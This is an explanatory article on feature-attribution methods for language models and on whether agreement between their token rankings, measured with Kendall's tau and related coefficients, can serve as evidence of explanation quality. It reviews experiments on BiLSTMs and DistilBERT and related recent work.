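# Rank agreement between feature-attribution methods as a measure of explanation quality

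## How attribution methods rank tokens and how two rankings are compared

A feature-attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. In language processing the parts are usually tokens, the words or word fragments into which a text is split before the model processes it. Developers use the scores to find out why a model went wrong, and a content moderator might use them to see which phrase in a post triggered a misinformation filter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several families of methods, which perturb the input, take gradients, fit a simple local model, compute Shapley values or read off attention weights. Many of the methods date from 2016 and 2017, and researchers have since adapted them to models that generate whole texts instead of a single label.

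Attribution methods often give tokens different scores for the same prediction. One way to decide which method to trust is to rank the tokens by score and measure how closely the ranking matches that of an established method. Jain and Wallace (2019) introduced this test to the debate over attention weights in *Attention is not Explanation*. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) called the practice "agreement as evaluation" and argued against it in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*.

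### From scores to a ranking

A sentiment classifier that outputs the probability that a film review is negative might give 0.90 for the sentence "The plot drags badly." (All numbers for this sentence are invented.) The simplest attribution method deletes one word at a time and runs the classifier again. Without "drags" the output falls to 0.60, so "drags" gets a score of 0.30. The last column of the table shows scores from a second method, Integrated Gradients, for the same sentence and classifier.

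| Token | Output without it | Deletion score | Integrated Gradients score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| plot | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| drags | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| badly | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Sorting each column by score ranks the tokens. Deletion gives the order "drags", "badly", "plot", "The", while Integrated Gradients gives "badly", "drags", "plot", "The". Sorting discards the size of the gaps between scores. In the deletion column, "drags" leads "badly" by 0.10 and "plot" leads "The" by only 0.04, but each pair is one place apart in the ranking.

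Many methods give negative scores to tokens that count against the prediction, and whoever builds the ranking must decide whether a large negative score belongs at the bottom or near the top. Jain and Wallace rank tokens by the absolute value of their scores, so a token that counts strongly for or against the prediction ranks high.

### What each method computes

**Attention weights.** An attention mechanism is a component of the model itself. By the time it operates, the network has computed a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, for each position $t$ in the text. The mechanism assigns each hidden state a raw score and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

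$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(\phi(h, Q)), \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Here $\phi$ is a learned scoring function and $Q$ is a query vector, such as a representation of the question in question answering. The prediction comes from the weighted sum $h_\alpha$, but the weight $\alpha_t$ does not necessarily measure the importance of token $t$, because $h_t$ also carries information from neighbouring tokens. A large weight at the position of "drags" therefore applies to a blend of the sentence, which may not be centred on "drags".

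**Gradient and input-times-gradient.** A token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output $f$ changes when one of those numbers, $x_i$, changes slightly. Input-times-gradient multiplies each number by its gradient, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, and sums the products over the token's embedding. In a linear model, each product is the coefficient times the input value, which is how practitioners have long interpreted linear models.

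The "gradient" measure in Jain and Wallace is the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to the word's entry in a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. They compute this derivative with the attention weights held fixed. By the chain rule, it equals the dot product of the word's embedding and the output's gradient with respect to that embedding, so the measure is input-times-gradient without the sign. Neely and colleagues accordingly list it as input-times-gradient.

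A well-known problem with gradients is that they can be zero for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both gradient measures give $x$ a score of 0, even though changing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

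**Leave-one-out**, the deletion method from the table, scores token $t$ by the change in output when that token is removed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. On film-review sentences, they found that some words had strongly negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. For example, "skip" scored −0.83 in the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". Jain and Wallace instead take half the sum of the absolute changes in all label probabilities, which with two labels equals the absolute change in either probability.

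Deletion fails when words are redundant. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, removing just one leaves the prediction unchanged, so both score zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes this problem.

**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues deal with the flat region by measuring the gradient in many places instead of one. Their method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information; for text they recommend an embedding of all zeros. It then averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

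$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(p(s)\big)\, ds, \qquad p(s) = (1-s)\,x' + s\,x$$

Here $p(s)$ is the point a fraction $s$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i f$ is short for $\partial f/\partial x_i$. For the flat-topped function with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the table, the Integrated Gradients scores add up to 0.40, so the classifier's output on the baseline must have been 0.50. 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually approximate the integral well enough.

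**DeepLIFT**, from Shrikumar and colleagues, also starts from a reference input but needs only one backward pass through the network. It computes the difference between each neuron's activation on the actual input and on the reference input, then divides that difference among the neuron's inputs so that their contributions sum to it. For a neuron with a single input, the rule is $\Delta y/\Delta x$, the average slope between the reference and actual values, whereas a gradient is the slope at one point. These ratios, called multipliers, chain from layer to layer much as derivatives do. On the flat-topped function, the multiplier is 1/2 and the score is again 1.

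The two methods can still give different scores in a real network. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the chain rule does not hold in general for finite differences. As a result, two networks that compute the same function can receive different DeepLIFT scores.

**LIME.** LIME treats the model as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove random subsets of words from the text, record the model's output for each mutilated version, and fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. Versions closer to the original count for more. In symbols, the fit minimises

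$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $z$ is a mutilated text, $z'$ the list of 1s and 0s that records which words it kept, $g$ the linear model and $D$ a distance. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Because the subsets are random, so to some extent are the scores; Neely and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per text.

**Shapley values.** The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the tokens are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of token $i$ is the average amount by which adding it changes the output, over every order in which the $n$ tokens could arrive:

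$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which Shapley values and Integrated Gradients disagree. A model outputs the smaller of two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, and both have a baseline of zero. Shapley values are computed by changing the inputs from baseline to their actual values one at a time and averaging each input's effect over the two possible orders. The first change has no effect because the other input is still zero, and the second raises the output to 1, so each input gets 1/2. Integrated Gradients moves both inputs together along a straight line from the baseline. Because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along that line, it gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" which result to prefer.

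Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the Shapley approach its best-known form, SHAP. They consider explanations that, like LIME's, add up one term per feature that is present. They prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once:

- The terms add up to the model's output.
- Missing features get zero.
- A feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger, whatever the other inputs are.

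The proof takes the meaning of "missing" as fixed, and for text there are several candidates (deleting the token, masking it, zeroing its embedding).

The trouble with exact Shapley values is cost. A 20-token sentence has 1,048,576 subsets, and hence the approximations. **Deep-SHAP** builds on DeepLIFT: it computes Shapley values for small components of the network, where they are easy to find, and passes them backwards with DeepLIFT's multipliers. **Grad-SHAP** builds on Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as Integrated Gradients averaged over many baselines drawn from the data:

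$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,s}\Big[(x_i - x'_i)\;\partial_i f\big(p(s)\big)\Big]$$

The average is over baselines $x'$ and fractions $s$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with $p(s)$ as before. With a single fixed baseline, this expression is exactly Integrated Gradients. Each approximation is therefore closely related to an older method, and a high correlation between the two is weak evidence of anything except the computation they share.

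*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that several of the methods fit a linear model to the network. They differ in the neighbourhood over which they fit it and in how they measure the error. The neighbourhood is a vanishingly small region around the input for a plain gradient, the set of scaled-down copies of the input for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, and the text with random words missing for LIME. This description does not apply to DeepLIFT.

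### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Highlighting "drags" and "badly" is plausible to anyone who reads English, but it is faithful only if the classifier relied on those words rather than, say, the length of the sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

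Researchers compare attribution methods with one another because they usually have no correct ranking to check them against. A linear classifier that adds up one weight per word comes close to providing one, since anyone can look up its weight for a word such as "drags". A trained neural network has millions of parameters, but no single weight that gives a word's contribution.

People cannot fill the gap either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. Annotators can mark the words that *ought* to matter, but this again measures plausibility, and it is least useful when the model is wrong, which is often when people want an explanation.

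Inspecting odd results doesn't settle much either, because a strange highlight could come from a faulty attribution method as well as from the model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that the word "charles" triggered "yes or no". They read this as an undesirable correlation the model had learned, which seems likely enough. But they also report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the model, faults in the method and side effects of altering the data, so they argued from axioms instead.

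*Ground truth* here means token importance that researchers know independently of any attribution method, usually because they built the data or the model to determine it. They might plant a word in the training texts that decides the label. An ordinary trained network has no ground truth, and the *ideal ranking*, the supposed correct order of the tokens, is unobserved.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

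The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which works on pairs of tokens. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same token of the two ahead, and discordant if they put different tokens ahead. Among $n$ tokens there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The four tokens of "The plot drags badly" make six pairs. The deletion ranking and the Integrated Gradients ranking agree on the order of five pairs and disagree only on "drags" and "badly", so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A tau of 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, which is what two unrelated rankings give on average.

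The share of token pairs that are in the same order in both rankings equals (1 + τ)/2. Jain and Wallace show a negative film review in which the word "waste" has much of the attention weight, and report a τ of 0.29 between the attention weights and the gradient measure. About 65% of the word pairs are therefore in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A single disagreement lowers tau less in a longer text. With four tokens, one swap of neighbours lowers tau by about 0.33. Sentences in one standard film-review collection average 19 tokens, and a sentence of that length has 171 pairs, so the same swap lowers tau by about 0.01. The swap has the same effect anywhere in the ranking, which later work tries to correct. Published figures are usually averages over many texts. Neely and colleagues, for example, sampled 500 test texts for each trained model.

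Papers on this topic also use two other coefficients, which range from −1 to 1 like tau. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two methods' scores follow a straight line. It is 1 when one method's scores are an exact increasing linear function of the other's, −1 when they are an exact decreasing linear function, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient applied to the rank positions, so 1 means identical orders, −1 means reversed orders, and 0 means no linear relation between the positions. For the two methods in the table, tau is 0.67, Spearman's coefficient is 0.80 and Pearson's is 0.86, so a tau from one paper is not comparable with a Pearson coefficient from another. Neely and colleagues computed all three and found that the choice made little difference to their results.

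### The models and tasks in the main experiments

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of network. The older is the bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), or BiLSTM, which processes the tokens one at a time in both directions and updates a vector at each token. Jain and Wallace put a single attention layer on top, which gives each token one weight, and these weights directly rank the tokens.

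The other model is DistilBERT, a smaller version of the pre-trained language model BERT. It is a transformer. In every layer, each token's new vector is a weighted mixture of all the tokens' vectors, followed by further processing. Every layer therefore has attention weights for every pair of tokens, with no obvious way to reduce them to one number per token. Neely and colleagues use *attention rollout*, Abnar and Zuidema's method, which combines the weights across layers on the assumption that tokens mix linearly and only through attention. They take the resulting scores for a marker token at the start of the input. A low correlation between DistilBERT's "attention" and another method may therefore reflect the rollout assumption as much as the attention weights. In their experiments, DistilBERT had about 67 million trainable parameters and the BiLSTM about 12.6 million.

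The tasks also come in two types. In single-text tasks, the model labels one text, for example a film review as positive or negative. In text-pair tasks, it judges how two texts relate, such as whether one sentence follows from another or whether two Quora questions are duplicates. A word's importance in a pair depends on the other text. For example, "outdoors" matters a lot if the second sentence places the same people in a kitchen, but hardly at all if it gives their ages. Neely and colleagues' BiLSTM computes attention over each text separately and compares the two resulting vectors, while DistilBERT processes the pair as one joined sequence.

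## The case for judging explanations by agreement

By 2019, papers on language processing often showed a text as a heat map of attention weights and treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the prediction. Jain and Wallace knew of no formal test of this interpretation, so they proposed one based on agreement. If attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should correlate with other measures of how much each token mattered.

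"Attention is not Explanation" compares attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out because each of those measures has a definite meaning for the model under study, whereas an attention weight is only a coefficient in a sum of hidden states. But someone who sees "waste" highlighted in a heat map of a film review will probably infer that the model would have answered differently without the word. Leave-one-out measures whether it would have, so the test in effect compares attention weights with the meaning that readers already give them.

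### Attention against gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTMs with an attention layer on seven text-classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and one sentence-pair task. For every test text, they ranked the tokens by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out score. They computed Kendall's tau between the attention ranking and each of the other two, then averaged over the texts. They repeated the procedure with a much simpler "averaging" encoder, in which each token's hidden state depends only on that token's embedding.

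The table gives the mean tau for six of the tasks. A range covers the separate averages for each label.

| Task | Mean length in tokens | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
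| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge notes) | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN (questions about news stories) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

A tau of 0.40 on SST means that attention and gradients put about 70% of word pairs in the same order. On one of the two newsgroup labels, they agree on 54% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Statistical significance is a poor guide to the strength of agreement here, because longer texts have more word pairs, which makes a weak correlation easier to detect. Nearly all the correlations were significant on IMDb, where texts are longer, but only about 59% were on SST, though the average correlations hardly differ.

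The contrast between the two encoders follows from how attention enters the output. Write the output as $\hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$, where $\theta$ holds the final layer's weights and $\sigma$ squashes the result into a probability. With the attention weights held fixed, the chain rule gives the gradient for any number $x_t$ in token $t$'s input:

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_t} = \sigma'(\theta \cdot h_\alpha) \sum_s \alpha_s \; \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

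In the averaging encoder, $x_t$ affects only the hidden state at its own position, so the gradient is the token's attention weight $\alpha_t$ times a factor that depends on the word. In the BiLSTM, $x_t$ affects the hidden states at every position, so the gradient mixes all the attention weights. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing causes the low correlations.

The averaging encoder therefore works as a positive control. Tau is high in a network where a token's weight does scale its contribution. The correlation between leave-one-out scores and attention was also higher for the averaging encoder than for the BiLSTM, by about 0.375 on average.

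### Could noise explain the low figures?

Tau gives every pair of tokens the same weight. Most words in a 179-word review have almost no effect on the prediction, and if their ranking is more or less random, it will pull tau towards zero even when two methods agree on the few words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this shortcoming.

They answered by comparing the two reference methods, leave-one-out and gradients, with each other. Averaged over the texts, leave-one-out's agreement with gradients was over 0.2 higher than its agreement with BiLSTM attention. Gradients' agreement with leave-one-out was about 0.25 higher than their agreement with attention. SNLI was the only exception. If unimportant words alone explained the low agreement with attention, they should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much.

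This comparison is the best argument in the paper because it doesn't depend on how high a good tau should be. It uses the agreement between two established methods, gradients and leave-one-out, as the standard. It also means that anyone who thinks the attention ranking is close to correct must think that gradients and leave-one-out are both far from correct and err in similar ways.

Both methods measure how the output responds when a word changes, so they could rank even trivial words similarly for reasons unrelated to attention. Unimportant words would then add less noise to the comparison between them than to the other comparisons. The averaging encoder's results reduce this worry somewhat, since correlations were high on the same texts, with the same trivial words.

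Jain and Wallace cautioned against treating gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they called how strongly attention should correlate with them "admittedly subjective". They also left open that attention might agree with the other measures on the top few words. They still concluded that poor correlation with several measures at once should make practitioners hesitate. In a separate test, they shuffled the attention weights or searched for very different ones, and the prediction often hardly changed.

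### From a warning to a score

In that paper, agreement is a minimum requirement that attention does not meet. Later work used the same correlations to decide which of several explanations is better, which is a more demanding use of the correlations.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to rank a transformer's input tokens by tracing attention back to the input. Raw attention weights were a poor basis for ranking because tokens mix at every layer, and the weights were almost uniform in the upper layers of the network they studied. Both methods treat the network as a graph in which every position links to the positions one layer below. Both also average each layer's attention matrix $W$ with the identity matrix, $A = \tfrac{1}{2}W + \tfrac{1}{2}I$, to represent the residual connection, which carries a token's vector past the attention step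 unchanged.

*Attention rollout* multiplies the weights along each path from the top of the graph to an input token, then adds the products. This is the same as multiplying the matrices $A$ of successive layers. *Attention flow* treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between the top and each input token.

To find out whether the remedies helped, they trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. On 2,000 test sentences they computed Spearman correlations with gradients and with "blank-out", a relative of leave-one-out that replaces a token with an unknown-word marker. For the top layer, the averages were:

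| Ranking | Correlation with blank-out | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Abnar and Zuidema concluded that rollout and flow both improve on raw attention, and that flow is the more reliable of the two. This experiment solidly supports the first conclusion, but the second depends on the reference method and the layer. Flow does better on gradients and in most of the middle layers, but rollout matches it on blank-out at the top.

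The researchers chose subject-verb agreement as the task because grammar suggests which word should matter. For example, a verb following "the key to the cabinets" must agree with "key". However, they used this knowledge only to discuss a few examples and based the overall comparison on the correlations.

Results were much weaker for a second model, DistilBERT. On 100 film-review sentences, its top-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The paper still described rollout and flow as slightly better. But the standard deviations across sentences were about 0.2, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.02, so gaps of 0.04 and 0.05 are weak evidence that either method is better.

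In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) used agreement to test sparse attention, a popular design choice. Ordinary attention gives every position some weight, while sparse attention sets many weights to exactly zero. Its advocates hoped that the few remaining positions would show what the model had used. The team trained BiLSTMs and small transformers with both kinds of attention on IMDb, SST and 20 Newsgroups, then computed the same correlations as Jain and Wallace.

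On IMDb, sparse attention lowered the BiLSTM's tau with gradients from 0.36 to 0.31 and its tau with leave-one-out from 0.31 to 0.25. It also lowered the transformer's tau with gradients from 0.67 to 0.44. When Meister and colleagues varied sparsity on this dataset, the correlation tended to fall as sparsity rose. They suggested that sparsity, if anything, makes attention a less faithful explanation.

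In the full results from Meister and colleagues, sparse attention lowered tau in seven of twelve comparisons and raised it in five, across three datasets, two architectures and two reference methods. The largest rise, from 0.25 to 0.45, was between the BiLSTM's attention and gradients on SST. A safer reading is that sparsity did not reliably improve agreement, which was enough to undercut the claims for it. Meister and colleagues also drew an inference about faithfulness from importance measures, and in the same paragraph repeated the warning that these measures are not ground truth.

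Agreement was much higher when they correlated attention with the importance of hidden states instead of tokens. For BiLSTMs with sparse attention, tau was between 0.97 and 0.99. Much of this agreement is automatic, since a hidden state with zero weight drops out of the sum. But the result fits the earlier diagnosis that attention can identify the hidden states a model uses without identifying the words.

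Neely and colleagues cite Mohankumar and colleagues, who took a higher correlation between attention and Integrated Gradients as a sign that their modified BiLSTM had more faithful attention.

### Agreement in recent work on language models

The comparative argument made against attention in BiLSTMs in 2019 has since been used in a method's favour. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) compares versions of attention rollout by how closely each one reproduces the influence of different text positions on the output, again using blank-out and gradients as the references. Across ten models, a version with adaptive weights for the residual connection had a mean distance of 0.10 from the blank-out results, where 0 would be a perfect match. Rollout with a fixed weight scored 0.63, and rollout without the residual connection scored 0.64. Blank-out and gradients were themselves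 0.06 apart, and the paper uses that gap to judge how much of the 0.10 matters.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) report a more demanding check in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They wanted to know how a hint in the prompt affects a language model's reasoning. They trained a small module to edit the model's internal state at each token position, so that the model would behave as if the hint had been added or removed. They then used Integrated Gradients to score how much each edit contributed.

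To validate the scores, Im and colleagues switched off single edits and measured the damage, which is leave-one-out applied to edits. For each text, they tested the five edits with the highest scores and five random ones. The median Spearman correlation between score and damage was 0.58 for the model Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. They also tried a crude alternative, the size of each edit, which reached 0.36 and 0.53. The 0.68 is less impressive when compared with the 0.53 from size alone. The sampling also raises the correlation, because five top scorers and five random edits are easier to rank than ten edits of similar importance.

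Researchers now apply the same reasoning to what language models report about themselves. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) gave four language models financial records and asked for the probability of an outcome such as bankruptcy. Separately, they asked each model whether a given feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact on the classification. They then computed SHAP values for the models' predictions and checked whether the direction of each feature's effect matched what the model had reported.

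Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and the prompt, while guessing among three answers would give 33%. AlMarri and colleagues concluded that the models could not identify a feature's impact on their own classifications. The comparison concerns directions and table columns rather than token rankings, but the inference has the same form. They contrast a model's stated view with "what they actually do (SHAP)", treating SHAP as the truth. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) similarly calls a comparison between self-explanations and SHAP a "direct faithfulness audit".

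The SHAP reference also has weaknesses. Running SHAP on a language model took a lot of computation, so AlMarri and colleagues estimated the values from four random feature orders for each of 250 records per dataset. And with only 47 numerical features across the three datasets, a model that scores 25% on them may not be reliably worse than chance.

Agreement has also become a training target. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, had language models answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers. They computed how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and scored the explanation by the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This compares one attribution method across two outputs, whereas the earlier papers compared two methods on one output.

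For an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on commonsense questions, the mean correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a version of Integrated Gradients. Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer high-scoring explanations. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions but not from one attribution method to the other. Training can therefore bring a model's explanations closer to LIME's attributions without bringing them closer to those of Integrated Gradients.

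Some recent papers measure agreement and faithfulness separately. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, compared the sentences that language models picked as influential in classroom transcripts with the sentences that SHAP ranked highest. They used the overlap only to describe how similar the selections were. To test faithfulness, they deleted the selected sentences and measured the change in the predicted score.

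### The two assumptions

What would have to be true for a correlation with gradients to measure the quality of an explanation? Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, the workshop paper that preceded *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, traced the practice to an assumption about an unobserved ideal. Spelled out, the argument has two steps:

1. The quality of an explanation rises monotonically with the correlation between its token ranking and the ideal ranking.
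2. The correlation with a reference method can stand in for the correlation with the ideal ranking.

In the first step, *Order in the Court* says that quality "decreases monotonically" with the correlation, but the argument requires quality to fall as the correlation falls.

The first step is true almost by definition for anyone who accepts that an ideal ranking exists. If an explanation is meant to report how much each token mattered, a ranking closer to the true order is a better explanation. The step doesn't specify how much better, so a tau of 0.6 need not be twice as good as a tau of 0.3.

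The argument depends mostly on the second step. Abnar and Zuidema prefer flow to raw attention because it correlates better with blank-out, which assumes that it also correlates better with the ideal. Using several reference methods with different weaknesses, such as gradients and leave-one-out, makes this assumption easier to defend. A ranking that agrees with both is less likely to owe its score to the quirks of either, and disagreement with both is a reason to doubt a ranking.

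Jain and Wallace need only a weaker version of the second step. They must assume that an attention ranking close to the ideal would be unlikely to correlate so poorly with both reference methods while those two methods correlate better with each other. They don't have to rank two candidates by small differences in tau.

Disagreement between methods looks worst if, as Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argue in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision. If two methods then rank the tokens differently, at least one of them must be unfaithful, and perhaps both are. In the invented example "The plot drags badly", deletion ranks "drags" first and Integrated Gradients ranks "badly" first. On this view, the classifier relied more on one of these words than the other, so one method ranks them in the wrong order.

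If the premise holds, the conclusion follows logically and doesn't depend on trusting any particular reference method. But the argument applies only when methods disagree, and we can't use it to tell which method is wrong or whether two methods that agree are both right.

Jukić and colleagues, whose experiments try to raise agreement, also make a practical case for measuring it. Tests that delete words can produce nonsense unlike anything in the model's training data, and some other tests require retraining the model many times. Tests that plant artificial words in the data reveal the importance of those words but little about the rest. Measuring agreement requires only the trained model and a second attribution method. The researchers recommend it as one of several tests that each have drawbacks but give more credible results together than alone.

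## The case against agreement as evaluation

Jain and Wallace could use gradients and leave-one-out as a standard for attention because those two methods agreed with each other. At first, even critics did not challenge this part of the argument. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the experiments with altered attention weights, which treat the weights as independent of the rest of the model. They repeated the correlation results without disputing them, and a later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), describes them as having found the correlation test valid.

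Neely and colleagues asked whether newer attribution methods also agree with each other, and whether they still do on a transformer. They reported the same correlations in a 2021 workshop paper and its extended 2022 version, but argued from them somewhat differently in each.

### The experiment

The experiment covers LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, with attention (rollout, in DistilBERT's case) as a sixth way to rank tokens.

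Neely and colleagues trained both networks on five datasets. IMDb and SST-2 (film reviews) are single-text tasks, while SNLI, MNLI (which is similar to SNLI) and Quora are text-pair tasks. They trained each network three times per dataset from different random seeds, drew 500 test texts per trained model, and averaged Kendall's tau over the texts and seeds. To save computing time, they left out IMDb reviews longer than 240 tokens, about 22% of the collection.

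The table averages their pairwise figures. Like Neely and colleagues' own averages, it omits two pairs, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, because the methods in each pair share computation that would inflate the result.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attribution methods with each other | BiLSTM: attention with attribution methods | DistilBERT: attribution methods with each other | DistilBERT: attention with attribution methods |
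|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MNLI | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Quora | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| All five | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Two attribution methods put about 83% of token pairs in the same order for the BiLSTM on film reviews, but only about 55%, close to chance, for DistilBERT over all datasets. Poor training can't explain the lower agreement, since DistilBERT was the more accurate model on all five datasets.

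Individual texts vary a lot around these averages. For DistilBERT on SST-2 sentences, tau between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.19. Tau between two random orderings of 19 tokens, the average sentence length in that dataset, would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.17. It would therefore be hard to tell the two methods' rankings from random orderings using the tau values alone.

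Methods that share an algorithm did much better. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the five datasets.

| Pair | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.65–0.97 | 0.39–0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.58–0.87 | 0.45–0.60 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.22–0.81 | 0.04–0.18 |

The last row is odd because Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet on DistilBERT each is far more similar to the older method whose computation it borrows than to the other.

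Other teams have found similarly low agreement on transformers. Jukić and colleagues ran DistilBERT on four single-text datasets, using five seeds and the full test sets, and got a tau between 0.10 and 0.13 for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. In *Thermostat*, a public collection of precomputed attributions, Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller (2021) compared LIME with Integrated Gradients on BERT. They got 0.10 on MNLI and 0.03 on IMDb, compared with Neely and colleagues' 0.18 and 0.11 on DistilBERT. But they joined all the texts in a dataset into one list before ranking the tokens, which also compares words from different texts, so the two studies' results are less alike than they appear. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, reported widespread disagreement on tables and images as well as text.

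The BiLSTM figures have held up less well. Jukić and colleagues used the same architecture with different word embeddings and found that the tau between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients was only 0.28 on IMDb and 0.35 on SST, compared with 0.73 and 0.87 in the earlier experiment. Agreement between two reference methods evidently depends on training details, even in the kind of network where they agree most.

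### The comparison of 2019 on a transformer

On the BiLSTM, the new experiment supports Jain and Wallace's comparison. Attention's average agreement is 0.18, compared with 0.43 for the attribution methods, and the gap is widest on film reviews. On SNLI, however, attention's average is higher, at 0.27 compared with 0.22. SNLI was also the only exception Jain and Wallace reported, though they used different reference methods.

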